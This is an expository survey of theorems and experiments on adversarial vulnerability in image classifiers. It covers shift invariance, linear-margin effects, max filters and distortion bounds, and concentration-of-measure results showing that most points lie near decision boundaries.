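A random point will almost never land in a region of tiny volume, but an attacker doesn't pick points at random. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this difference can matter. In its model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the two balls are 0.1 apart, and the boundary is a flat sheet halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat sheet through its centre, so little of it reaches the wrong side of the boundary.

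For evenly spread data in 3,072 dimensions, the theorems imply that the classifier is right at least 98.9% of the time. They also imply that at least 98.9% of points are either misclassified already or become so after a well-chosen change of length 0.1. A random change of up to that length leads to a wrong label at most 4.2% of the time, and this bound falls towards zero as the dimension grows.

They found the same pattern in networks trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes at a time. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes, up to ten times the size of the successful attack, and most didn't change the label. Adding random noise during training lowered accuracy considerably and barely reduced the vulnerability.

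To measure vulnerability, then, one has to ask how likely a picture is to have a differently labelled neighbour. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, call this the boundary susceptibility probability, *B*, the chance that a picture lies within a distance *r* of one that the classifier labels differently. They compare it with two kinds of excess error, both measured against the best possible classifier when nobody attacks. *E*₀ is the classifier's excess error without an attack, and *E*ᵣ is its excess error under the worst attack of size *r*. For every two-label classifier and every distribution of pictures,

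$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_0 + B) \;\le\; E_r \;\le\; E_0 + B$$

The damage an attacker can do is therefore the ordinary error plus *B*, to within a factor of two. This estimate does not involve the volume of a ball. *B* depends on where the classifier's boundary lies and on which pictures occur. With the brightness classifier and *r* = 1, *B* is over 99.9% for random static, but zero if every picture that occurs is either clearly dark or clearly bright.

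Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, some ordinary errors or vulnerable points are unavoidable, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Where the correct label switches, a classifier can ignore the switch and make ordinary errors, or follow it and have vulnerable points on both sides. But they assume that pictures occur everywhere in the cube, with a density that never drops below some minimum, which isn't true of photographs. The unavoidable share of errors and vulnerable points also shrinks to zero as the attack gets smaller.

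### The extension to graphs

Turnbull and Čevora think instability is worse for other kinds of data than for images. One example is a graph, which is a set of nodes with links between some of them. The order in which a computer lists the nodes is arbitrary, so a graph with *k* nodes has *k*! (*k* factorial) equivalent versions. When *k*! replaces the number of shifts, their bound no longer tends to zero, and they infer that adding detail to a graph would "increase the instability inherent in the problem".

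This treats an upper bound as a lower bound. With ε = 0.1, the new bound falls until *k* is about 16, then rises, passes 1 at *k* = 43 and reaches about 10^18 at *k* = 100. The whole cube has a volume of 1, so from *k* = 43 on, the bound no longer limits how much of the cube the balls fill. They may still fill almost none of it, because the *k*! balls can overlap heavily and the bound adds up their volumes as if they didn't.

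The brightness classifier ignores the order of its inputs, so it has *k*! symmetries, but it can still be stable. If all the values in an input come from one of the two clusters used earlier (0 to 0.3 or 0.7 to 1), the L∞ robust radius is again at least 0.2, however large *k* is.

The bound also grows only because it uses one number per node and leaves out the links. Computers often store a graph as a table with an entry for every pair of nodes. For 100 nodes that makes 4,950 entries, so the balls have 4,950 dimensions rather than 100. One ball of radius 1 then has a volume of about 10^−6096. The 100! ≈ 10^158 ways to order the nodes raise the total volume to at most about 10^−5938, and it keeps falling as the graph grows. By the paper's reasoning, instability in graphs stored this way would fade with size, as it is supposed to in images.

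## Whether shift invariance makes classifiers fragile

Counting the shifted copies of a picture doesn't show that symmetry causes instability, but Singla and colleagues give a better reason to suspect that it does. They proved that shift invariance can drastically shrink the margin of a simple classifier, and in most of their tests the more shift-invariant networks were easier to attack. Their proofs cover classifiers that in effect add up pixel values. Other shift-invariant rules do much better on the same pictures, so the weakness comes mostly from the rule rather than the invariance.

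### Linear classifiers can only use brightness

Suppose a linear classifier has to give the same answer for all *d* cyclic shifts of a grey picture with *d* pixels. If the weighted sums for all *d* shifts are above the threshold, so is their average. Over the full set of shifts, each pixel value meets each weight exactly once, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

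The weights are the same for every picture, so this average depends only on total brightness. A linear classifier can therefore separate two classes, including all their shifted copies, only if every picture in one class is brighter overall than every picture in the other. Singla and colleagues also showed that the margin is widest when all pixels have equal weight, and that it then equals the gap in total brightness divided by √*d*.

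Their example has one picture in each class: a white dot on a grey background and a black dot in the same place. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, so distances are twice as large as on the 0-to-1 scale used so far. The two pictures differ by 2 in one pixel, so a boundary halfway between them gives each a robust radius of 1. A linear, shift-invariant classifier can use only the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for the white dot's picture and −1 for the black dot's. The margin then falls to 2/√*d* and the robust radius to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of pixels. For a 28-by-28 picture, *d* is 784 and the robust radius is 1/28, or about 0.036.

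Such a small radius makes the attack invisible. In an ordinary image file, darkening about 128 of the grey pixels by one brightness level each cancels the white dot's contribution to the total. Singla and colleagues saw the same effect in networks they trained on the two pictures. Fooling a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole picture, required an L2 change close to 1, which made the picture look plain grey. A change of about 1/√*d* fooled a shift-invariant convolutional network, and the attacked picture looked just like the original.

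### What very wide networks learn

Networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. To get closer to the nonlinear case, Singla and colleagues used earlier work showing that a network with infinitely many units behaves like a kernel method, which classifies a picture by its similarity to each training picture. They considered two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added before the ReLU), trained on only two pictures, *x* and its negative −*x*.

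For the fully connected network, the similarity of a new picture *z* to *x*, minus its similarity to −*x*, works out to twice the dot product of *z* and *x*. The boundary therefore crosses the line between the two training pictures halfway and at a right angle, which is the best place for it. The convolutional network compares every small patch of *z* with every small patch of *x* and averages the results. If a patch has *q* pixels, the difference in similarity is

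$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)$$

So the network again judges *z* by its total brightness alone, and its margin on the dots is again 2/√*d*.

One-pixel filters show why this happens. For a pixel with value *x*, a unit that responds to light pixels outputs ReLU(*x*), and one that responds to dark pixels outputs ReLU(−*x*). Subtracting the second output from the first gives exactly *x*. Averaging that difference over the picture gives the average brightness, so the network is linear despite its ReLUs.

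This theorem applies only to a narrow case with two layers, infinite width, no biases, average pooling and a pair of training pictures that are exact opposites. The networks that Singla and colleagues trained on the dots did not meet all of these assumptions but still behaved as predicted. This suggests that networks tend to learn the brightness rule in training, but it doesn't show that a shift-invariant network has to use it.

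### Better rules for the same dots

Shift invariance doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile, as a short calculation that isn't in the paper by Singla and colleagues shows. Suppose a classifier adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and labels the picture "white dot" if the sum is positive and "black dot" otherwise. Shifting a picture changes neither value, so the classifier is shift-invariant. A white dot scores 1 + 0 = 1 and a black dot scores 0 − 1 = −1.

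To flip the answer for a white dot, an attacker has to bring the brightest value down to some level *m* and push another pixel down to −*m*. The L2 size of that change is

$$\sqrt{(1-m)^2+m^2}$$

This is smallest at *m* = 1/2, where it is √½, or about 0.707. (Turning the white dot black takes a change of at least 1.) The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the radius is the same at any image size. No shift-invariant classifier can have a larger radius, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are √2 apart, and no boundary between them can be more than half that distance from both. The picture on the boundary has a half-strength white dot and a half-strength black dot, so a person couldn't say which class it belongs to either.

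Average pooling can do just as well if the network has biases. Replacing ReLU(*x*) with ReLU(*x* − 0.29), and ReLU(−*x*) with ReLU(−*x* − 0.29), makes both outputs zero when *x* is between −0.29 and 0.29. The network still averages over the whole picture, but many tiny changes no longer add up. The smallest successful attack is again to halve the white dot and add a half-strength black one.

| Shift-invariant rule | L2 radius at 28×28 | L2 radius at 224×224 | L∞ radius at 28×28, in brightness levels |
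|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.036 | 0.0045 | 0.16 |
| Average of values beyond ±0.29 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 37 |
| Brightest plus darkest pixel | 0.707 | 0.707 | 64 |

All three rules are invariant to every rearrangement of a picture's pixels, including the 784 shifts of a small picture. They have the same amount of symmetry, but their L2 radii differ by a factor of 20 for small pictures and about 160 for large ones.

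### The most that invariance can cost

The dots example generalizes to any two classes *A* and *B* where each class contains all the shifts of its own pictures and every picture in *A* is at least 2*r* from every picture in *B*. A classifier can label a new picture "A" if it is nearer to *A* than to *B*, and "B" otherwise.

This rule is shift-invariant. Cyclic shifts preserve distances and map each class onto itself, so a shifted picture is exactly as far from each class as the original is.

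Every picture in either class also has a robust radius of at least *r*. If *a* is in *A* and *x* is less than *r* away from it, then *x* is less than *r* from class *A*. For any picture *b* in *B*, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x-b\| \;\ge\; \|a-b\|-\|x-a\| \;>\; 2r-r \;=\; r$$

So *x* is nearer to *A* and keeps *A*'s label, and the same argument works for *B*. If the closest pair is exactly 2*r* apart, no classifier can guarantee robustness beyond a radius of *r* in L2 or L∞.

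The loss of robustness that shift invariance forces is therefore at most the distance the classes lose when all shifts of their images are added to them. In the dot example, adding the shifts reduces half the distance between the classes from 1 to 0.707. The rest of the drop, from 0.707 to 0.036, comes from using average brightness.

Even the first part of that drawback is debatable. If a white dot belongs to the same class wherever it appears, any accurate classifier has to handle the shifted pictures too. The infinitely wide fully connected network doesn't, because its score for a picture is proportional to the dot product with the training picture, which is zero for a dot anywhere else. It has a robust radius of 1 in the trained position, but in the other 783 positions every dot, white or black, lies exactly on the decision boundary.

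Shift invariance is a disadvantage when the correct label depends on position. For example, two pictures might consist of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, with one picture starting with white and the other with black. Shifting either picture by one pixel turns it into the other, so no shift-invariant classifier can tell them apart, although a classifier that uses the top left pixel can do so easily. But this task isn't shift-invariant, and Turnbull and Čevora's argument is about tasks that are.

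### Features that respect shifts

The nearest-class rule has to compare each new picture with all the known ones at every shift. Most classifiers instead compute a list of features and decide from those, so it matters whether shift-invariant features can separate the classes.

Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple shift-invariant feature, the max filter, in *Group-invariant max filtering*. A max filter slides a small template over the picture, multiplies the overlapping values and adds up the products at each position, and keeps the largest sum. In a convolutional network, this is a convolution followed by max-pooling over the whole picture. Changing the picture by an L2 distance d changes the feature by at most d times the template's L2 norm.

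If *M* is the max filter of a picture *x* with template *t*, the squared distance from *x* to the nearest shifted copy of *t* is

$$\|x\|^2+\|t\|^2-2M$$

The max filter is the brightest pixel's value when the template is a white dot, and the darkest pixel's value with the sign reversed when the template is a black dot. Both templates have length 1, so the larger max filter belongs to the nearer class, and "brightest plus darkest" is a short form of the nearest-class rule.

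Max filters also work for more than dots. Cahill and colleagues showed that for any finite set of different solid shapes, such as the letters of one font, one template per shape is enough to identify them wherever they appear. Each template is 1 on its shape and −1 around it. Cahill and colleagues also proved that for pictures with *d* pixels, almost any choice of 2*d* templates gives different features to any two pictures that aren't shifts of each other.

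Giving different pictures different features isn't enough for robustness, because the features might differ only slightly. A more useful measure is distortion, which is the largest ratio of feature distance to picture distance, divided by the smallest. The distance between two pictures here is the distance between their closest shifted copies. If the distortion is *D* and the classes are 2*r* apart, a nearest-class rule that works on the features guarantees a robust radius of at least *r*/*D*, which is the full *r* when *D* is 1.

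*Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees finite distortion for finite groups such as cyclic shifts. It covers max filters and shift-invariant ReLU networks without biases, as long as their features distinguish all images that aren't copies of each other under the group. But a finite distortion can still be enormous. For 784 shifts and 784 pixels, the 2022 theorem on random templates requires about 110 billion templates and guarantees a distortion of at most 5 × 10¹³. A general bound in *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) implies that features with a distortion below about 850 million exist for this case. Both bounds are too large to be useful as guarantees of robustness.

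The true values may be much lower. Mathematicians know them exactly for some simple symmetries. If a picture and its negative count as the same, the lowest possible distortion is √2. For *k* equally spaced rotations of a plane, it is *k* sin(π/(2*k*)), which is always less than π/2, or about 1.57. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) proves that max filters followed by a linear layer can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in both cases, and can reach it for symmetries built from reflections. The paper has no such proof for cyclic shifts in general.

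Das and Rosendal (2026), in *A sphere obstruction for the Hilbert shift quotient*, proved that for signals of unlimited length, every shift-invariant set of features has infinite distortion, even with infinitely many features. The same holds for pictures on a continuous plane. It follows that on finite grids the lowest possible distortion grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Das and Rosendal found the first version of the argument with ChatGPT 5.5, and a proof checker has confirmed the main theorem.

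This is the closest result in the literature to a theorem that shift invariance reduces robustness on finer grids. It applies when a single list of features must make ordinary distance reflect the distance between pictures, for all pictures at once. A classifier only has to keep its own classes apart, and the nearest-class rule does that without any features.

*Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and Mixon, 2023) showed that invariant features with finite distortion can't be differentiable everywhere. Features that are both shift-invariant and stable in this sense must therefore have kinks like those that made Turnbull and Čevora suspicious of max-pooling.

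### The experiments of 2021

None of this establishes what training does in practice, so Singla and colleagues tested it in several experiments. The cleanest used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 pictures of handwritten digits. Each network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters as large as the picture. Without padding (extra pixels around the edge), such a filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. More padding lets the filter slide further.

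Shift consistency is how often the label stays the same after a random shift. It was 18% without padding, 38% with 20 pixels of padding and 98% with 28. The more consistent networks lost more accuracy under both L2 and L∞ attacks.

A strength of this design is that it holds the number and size of the filters fixed. But the paper's convolutional networks average each filter's response over all its positions, and padding raises the number of positions from one to about 800. In the theory, averaging over many positions produces the fragile brightness rule, so the experiment can't separate the effect of invariance from the effect of averaging. A version with max-pooling would help separate them. MNIST digits are also centred, so a network that uses absolute position loses little on this test set, though it would do badly on digits elsewhere in the frame.

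The remaining comparisons are between different architectures:

| Pictures | Less shift-consistent, more robust | More shift-consistent, less robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35%), a sparse fully connected network (29%) | ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers (84% and 78%) | Two ResNets (87% and 88%) |

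The pattern is consistent, but these networks differ in much more than invariance. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and the fully connected network started out less accurate than the ResNets, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks got stronger. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ResNets also started well ahead of fully connected networks but fell behind them under strong attacks. Networks that classify more ordinary pictures correctly may do so by using fine detail, which an attacker can alter with only small changes to the image. That would produce the same pattern even if invariance had no effect.

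Singla and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside many networks) as an alternative explanation, because VGG networks without it were still more shift-consistent and less robust than AlexNet. The transformers and ResNets in the last row had the same pretraining data, but they differ in almost every other respect, and the gaps in consistency are only a few points. The attacks on the smaller collections took ten steps from a single starting point, so stronger attacks might have changed some of the rankings.

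The link between architecture and invariance hasn't held up well either. When Shifman and Weiss randomly shifted the crop by one pixel, DINOv2, a transformer, gave the same label 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.5% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

### Artificial signals

The most informative experiment used artificial data, for which it is possible to calculate how much robustness was available. Singla and colleagues created two data sets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, both classes consisted of random signals at right angles to one another. In the second, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other waves with even frequencies. They trained both kinds of network and measured the average L2 size of a successful attack.

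The table shows the results for 50 signals per class. The two "best radius" columns come from a separate calculation, which assumes all signals have length 1.

| Signals | Best radius, original signals only | Best radius, all shifts included | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.707 | about 0.67 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.129 | 0.272 |

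For the random signals, adding all the shifts brings the classes only about 5% closer, but the convolutional network is 71% less robust than the fully connected one. Invariance itself can't explain such a large loss of robustness.

For the waves, invariance doesn't reduce robustness, because waves of different frequencies stay orthogonal however far they are shifted. The convolutional network was twice as robust as the fully connected one. It can't have used average brightness, because every wave averages to zero, and by the theorem no linear shift-invariant classifier could separate these classes.

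Singla and colleagues suggest that dimension explains the difference. All shifts of a wave are combinations of the same sine and cosine, so they add no new directions, whereas the shifts of a single random signal can fill all 2,000 dimensions. They tentatively conclude that invariance does harm when it adds dimensions and so shrinks the linear margin, the widest gap a flat boundary can leave between the classes.

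A third data set supports the claim about the margin. It was used only with fully connected networks, so shift invariance played no role. Each signal combined its own random direction with a component shared by its class. With 200 signals per class, strengthening the shared component from 0 to 0.3 raised the average size of a successful attack from 0.060 to 0.170.

When the signals have no shared component, they are √2 apart however many there are, so the best radius is always 0.707. But the best flat boundary for *n* signals per class has a radius of only 1/√(2*n*).

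| Signals per class | Best flat boundary | Measured | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.707 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.707 |

The networks were barely more robust than a linear classifier, although a much better boundary exists. This looks like the same problem as with the dots. Training tends to find nearly linear rules, and shift invariance then reduces robustness to the extent that it leaves little information a linear rule can use to tell the classes apart.

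### Evidence on both sides

Singla and colleagues write that Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam reported a similar result for rotations in 2020: making convolutional networks more invariant to rotation lowered their adversarial robustness, whether the invariance came from training on rotated pictures or was partly built into the network.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for some data, the conflict between resisting small L∞ changes and resisting small rotations or shifts is unavoidable. In its toy task, one value in a grid is highly informative and the others are interchangeable. A classifier that relies on the informative value can resist small L∞ changes, but a small rotation or shift can move that value to any of *N* positions (49 if shifts go up to three pixels each way), hiding it among the others. A classifier that ignores those positions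 resists the shifts but has to rely on the remaining values.

This doesn't contradict the result about nearest classes. Here the informative value stands out only because of where it is, so allowing shifts brings the classes together. Objects in photographs may not be like that. A cat's face is recognisable by its shape wherever it is in the picture, which makes it more like the dots than the hidden value.

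Training for both kinds of robustness at once has proved difficult. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), the best combined method fell short of specialised networks in all but one of the settings tested. This gap could reflect a conflict in the data or the limits of the networks and training methods.

By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks. They report higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Running the new layers in parallel with ordinary ones worked better than stacking the two in sequence.

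But their theory doesn't explain the gain. Its central theorem shows that an equivariant network is equally sensitive on all transformed copies of a picture. The average-brightness rule has this property too, and its sensitivity to the right attack is equally bad everywhere. According to another of their theorems, equivariance suppresses changes along the orbit, where the picture only turns or grows, but leaves the network susceptible to changes in other directions, which include most invisible attacks. The side-by-side design also changes the architecture in ways unrelated to symmetry. The two attacks, FGSM (a single step) and PGD (several steps), both follow the network's gradients, so a network whose gradients are less useful to an attacker can look more robust than it is.

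Equivariance helps against the transformations it is designed for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to attacks that rotate the picture. These rotations are large changes in L2 or L∞ norm, so the finding is little evidence about whether equivariance helps against invisible changes.

A fairer test would change a network's invariance without changing its weights. Shifman and Weiss's method makes this possible by scoring every crop of a picture with a fixed formula and passing only the highest-scoring crop to the network, so a slightly shifted picture usually yields the same crop. With this step, the share of DINOv2's labels that a one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to about 1.3%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. One could compare attacks on the network with and without this step.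 However, an attacker might be able to change which crop scores highest, which would be a weakness of this particular way of achieving invariance.

### Ignoring the wrong things

"Invariance" has another, easily confused meaning in this literature. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described excessive invariance, where a classifier gives the same answer even after the picture has been changed to show something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) contrasts this failure with the usual one, where a classifier changes its answer even though the picture still shows the same thing.

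The brightness rule has both problems. It changes its answer for a white dot when the background gets imperceptibly darker. It also labels a visible black dot "white" if the background is one brightness level too light, because 783 tiny increases outweigh one dark pixel. Neither failure has much to do with shifts. Both happen because the rule measures the image's overall brightness instead of the dot's color.

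Ignoring the right features makes a classifier more robust. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't help distinguish the classes, and that adversarial training works by exploiting this tendency.

The target for robustness can also be set too high. Suppose the target radius is 0.8 around every white dot and every black dot. The picture with one half-strength dot of each colour is only 0.707 from both classes, so it would need both labels. A classifier that reaches 0.8 for all the white dots has to label some pictures "white" even though they are closer to a black dot.

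## Theorems that put most images near a boundary

Discrete labels guarantee that a boundary exists, but not that it lies close to many images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, if no class fills more than half of the space, nearly every point is close to a point with a different label, wherever the boundary runs. This geometric result is the strongest form of the argument from discrete labels, and it doesn't require symmetry.

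### Concentration of measure

In a simple example from Bastounis and colleagues, a classifier labels the northern half of a sphere of radius 1 "A" and the southern half "B". In *n* dimensions, a point's height above the equator is one of its *n* coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/*n* on average. A quantity that can't be negative is rarely many times its average, so at most 1/√*n* of the points lie further than *n*^(−1/4) from the equatorial plane. For *n* = 150,528, that distance is about 0.05, so at least 99.7% of the sphere lies within about 0.05 of the boundary. On an ordinary globe, the same band covers 5% of the surface.

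Moving the boundary away from the equator, or bending it, doesn't help as long as both classes keep half of the sphere. This follows from isoperimetry, the principle that a region of a given volume must have at least a certain amount of surface. In the plane, for example, a circle has the shortest outline of any shape with the same area. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a version for spheres that goes back to Paul Lévy. Among regions that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when every point within a distance ε of it is added. Any other boundary that divides the sphere in half therefore has at least as many points near it as the equator does.

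In many high-dimensional spaces, then, nearly all points lie close to any region that fills half of the space. This is concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express it with the concentration function

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}$$

Here *A* is any region with at least half of the probability μ, and *A*ε is *A* plus every point within ε of it. The function gives the largest share of points that can lie outside *A*ε, and in many high-dimensional spaces this share falls exponentially as ε grows.

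If a class fills at most half of the space, everything outside it fills at least half. Then only a few points can be far from a different label.

### The theorem for digital pictures

Dai and Gifford proved a version for pictures as computers store them, with *n* by *n* pixels and *h* colour values per pixel. It holds for every classifier and every class that contains at most half of all possible pictures. For any *c* above zero,

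$$\text{share of the class that resists all changes to } 2+c\sqrt{h}\,n \text{ values} \;<\; 2e^{-2c^2}$$

To cover 99% of a class, *c* has to be about 1.63. For a 224-by-224 colour picture this gives about 634 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%.

Under their theorem for L2, with *b* bits per value, less than 2e^(−*c*²/2) of a class resists every change of L2 size *c* + 2*n*√*h*/2^*b*. For that limit to be 1% at the usual 8 bits, *c* is 3.26 and the second term, which allows for rounding to 256 brightness levels, is 3.03. The total is about 6.3, while two random pictures of this size are about 158 apart. A change of 4/255 to every value, the RobustBench limit for ImageNet, has an L2 size of about 6.1.

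| Colour picture | Values to change, at most | L2 change, at most | Same L2 size as changing every value by | Distance between random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 93 (3%) | 3.7 | 17 levels | 22.6 |
| 224×224 | 634 (0.4%) | 6.3 | 4 levels | 158 |
| 1,024×1,024 | 2,889 (0.09%) | 17.1 | 2.5 levels | 724 |

The proof of the first theorem treats all possible pictures as a graph, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one value. The L0 distance between two pictures is the number of links on the shortest path between them. The core of a class is the set of pictures that stay in the class after any change to up to *k* values, so every picture within *k* steps of the core is also in the class. A theorem of L. H. Harper gives a minimum for how much a set in such a graph grows when it takes in everything within a given number of steps. Dai and Gifford use it to show that 634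 steps make a set at least 100 times larger, as long as the result fills no more than half of the graph. For *k* = 634, the core is therefore at most 1% of the class.

A smaller case shows why the number of changes grows only with the square root of the number of values. A random black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 50 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose one class contains all pictures with fewer than 50 white pixels. About 99.8% of these pictures have at least 35, so turning 15 black pixels white is enough to move them out of the class.

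Dai and Gifford showed that the general bound can't be much lower by analysing a classifier that labels a picture "bright" or "dark" according to its average value. Their estimate implies that at least 1% of the pictures in the "dark" class keep that label after any change to 94 values in a 224-by-224 picture. A direct calculation raises that number to about 290. The sum of a random picture's values has a standard deviation of about 112. The darkest 1% of the class fall short of the threshold by at least 2.58 standard deviations, or about 290, and changing one value can add at most 1 to the sum. So the smallest number of changes that is enough to change the label of 99% of the pictures in every such class is between about 290 and 634.

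In L2, finer brightness levels help the attacker. With only black and white, each value the attacker changes must change by 1, and the bound for 99% of a class is about 25. The bound falls to 6.3 with 256 levels and 3.3 with 65,536, because the attacker can spread tiny changes over many values.

Random noise seldom produces such a change, whether the photographs are large or small. Sutton and colleagues successfully attacked a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of ImageNet photographs, but 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large flipped the label for only 2.5% of the vulnerable photographs.

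### Small changes that people can see

Dai and Gifford's theorem applies to every way of labelling digital pictures, including labelling by eye. They imagine a person who views pictures on a monitor and gives each one a single label or none. A computer stores the answers, so the same picture always gets the same answer. If the person leaves static unlabelled, more than half of all possible pictures have no label, and the theorem applies to the labelled ones as a single class. For at least 99% of the labelled pictures, changing 634 values, or 367 whole pixels, is enough to make the person leave the picture unlabelled.

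Nobody could hide the cat in a clear photograph by altering 367 pixels, but clear photographs make up almost none of the labelled pictures. A cat remains recognisable under some noise, and stronger noise allows far more versions of the picture. If each pixel value may vary by up to 16 brightness levels either way instead of 8, the number of versions grows by a factor of more than 10^43,000. So in nearly all the pictures where a person can make out a cat, it is barely recognisable, and a little more damage would hide it.

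Small changes can also add meaning. Dai and Gifford laid a thin line drawing of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and the parachute is visible in both. In a 224-by-224 picture, 367 pixels are enough to outline a circle half as wide as the picture. If the line is 48 levels darker than a plain background, the outline has an L2 size of about 6.3. Darkening the whole picture by four levels has almost the same L2 size but is much harder to notice.

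So a small change may still be visible. The theorem limits only the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, and if that picture really shows something else, the new label is not an error. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matches human sight "ought not be robust to small perturbations", because human sight isn't robust to all of them.

### Why photographs can be exceptions

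The theorem's main limitation is that it gives equal weight to all arrays of pixel values, and nearly all of them are noise. There are about 10^362,508 possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If a class contains half of them, the 1% of the class that the theorem exempts still has about 10^362,505 members, which could include every photograph that anyone will ever take.

Photographs can be exceptions in small classes as well. Suppose a classifier labels every picture within an L2 distance of 20 of one photograph "match", and everything else "other". The photograph then has a robust radius of about 20, even though at least 99% of the "match" class lies within 6.3 of the boundary, as the theorem requires. Those pictures are noisy copies of the photograph, and they vastly outnumber the cleaner ones near the centre. Dai and Gifford's result therefore establishes claim 2, about most of image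 space, but leaves claim 3, about natural images, undecided.

Even claim 2 depends on the distance measure. Suppose a classifier looks only at the first value in the file and answers "high" if it is at least 0.5. Changing that value can flip any picture, so the L0 and L2 theorems hold easily. But an L∞ change of eight brightness levels flips only the pictures whose first value is near 0.5, about 6% of random pictures. So no theorem about all classifiers can show that an L∞ change this small flips most pictures. Shafahi and colleagues found their own bound weak for L∞ and explained that some regions do grow this slowly.

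The guarantee is somewhat stronger with more classes. If 1,000 classes each fill a thousandth of the cube, the inequality implies that an L∞ change of four levels can flip the labels of at least 12% of random pictures.

### Counting pictures by how often they occur

Two theorems from 2018 replace the count of all pictures with a probability distribution. Shafahi and colleagues describe each class *c* by a density on the cube and call its highest value *U*_c. A class that is spread evenly over the whole cube has *U*_c = 1, and one that is spread evenly over a tenth of it has *U*_c = 10. They draw a picture at random from a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. With a probability of at least

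$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

the classifier either gets the picture wrong already or does so after some L2 change of at most ε. (The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from its proof.)

For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, *U*_c is 2, and a change of size 1 is enough with probability at least 98.6%. This bound is much stronger than Dai and Gifford's 6.3, partly because the continuous cube involves no rounding and partly because the constants are sharper.

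Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to targeted attacks, showing that the same geometry limits how much an image must change to receive a particular wrong label. By the inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use, 99% of the cube lies within about 0.93 of any region that fills half of it, and still within about 2.2 of any region that fills only a thousandth.

The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, but *U*_c can grow enormously with it. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with attacks of L2 size 10 on a ResNet-50. For attacks of that size, the guarantee disappears once *U*_c passes about 10^138. For 224-by-224 images, a class exceeds this density if it is spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.997 instead of 1. The bound is therefore informative only for classes that nearly fill the cube, and it may give no guarantee for localised data, which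 occupy an exponentially small volume.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the cube's volume altogether. They assume that pictures come from a generator, a program that turns a list of *d* random numbers into a picture. The numbers follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The generator is smooth in the sense that moving the list by some distance moves the picture by at most *L* times that distance. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, the share that some change of size η or less can flip is at least

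$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

A classifier of pictures also divides the lists of numbers into regions, and the proof uses isoperimetry to show that most lists lie near a boundary between regions. A short step across that boundary changes the picture only slightly.

For η = 2*L*, the formula gives at least 83%. The size of such a change relative to a picture's length depends on *d*. If the pictures, as vectors, are about as long as the lists they come from, their typical length is about √*d*. With *L* = 1, a change of 2*L* is 20% of a picture's length for *d* = 100, but only 2% for *d* = 10,000.

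This comes closer to claim 3 than any count of pixel arrays, because the probability is over pictures that the generator produces. But smoothness is a strong assumption. If small steps in the list always make small changes in the picture, the generator can turn any cat picture gradually into any dog picture, so no gap can separate the two classes. Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version that allows jumps, but it gives no guarantee for changes smaller than the jump.

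The image across the boundary is also one that the generator can produce, so it may really show a dog rather than a damaged cat. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem would apply to people too. If people resist small changes, natural images can't come from the kind of generator the theorem assumes, one that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

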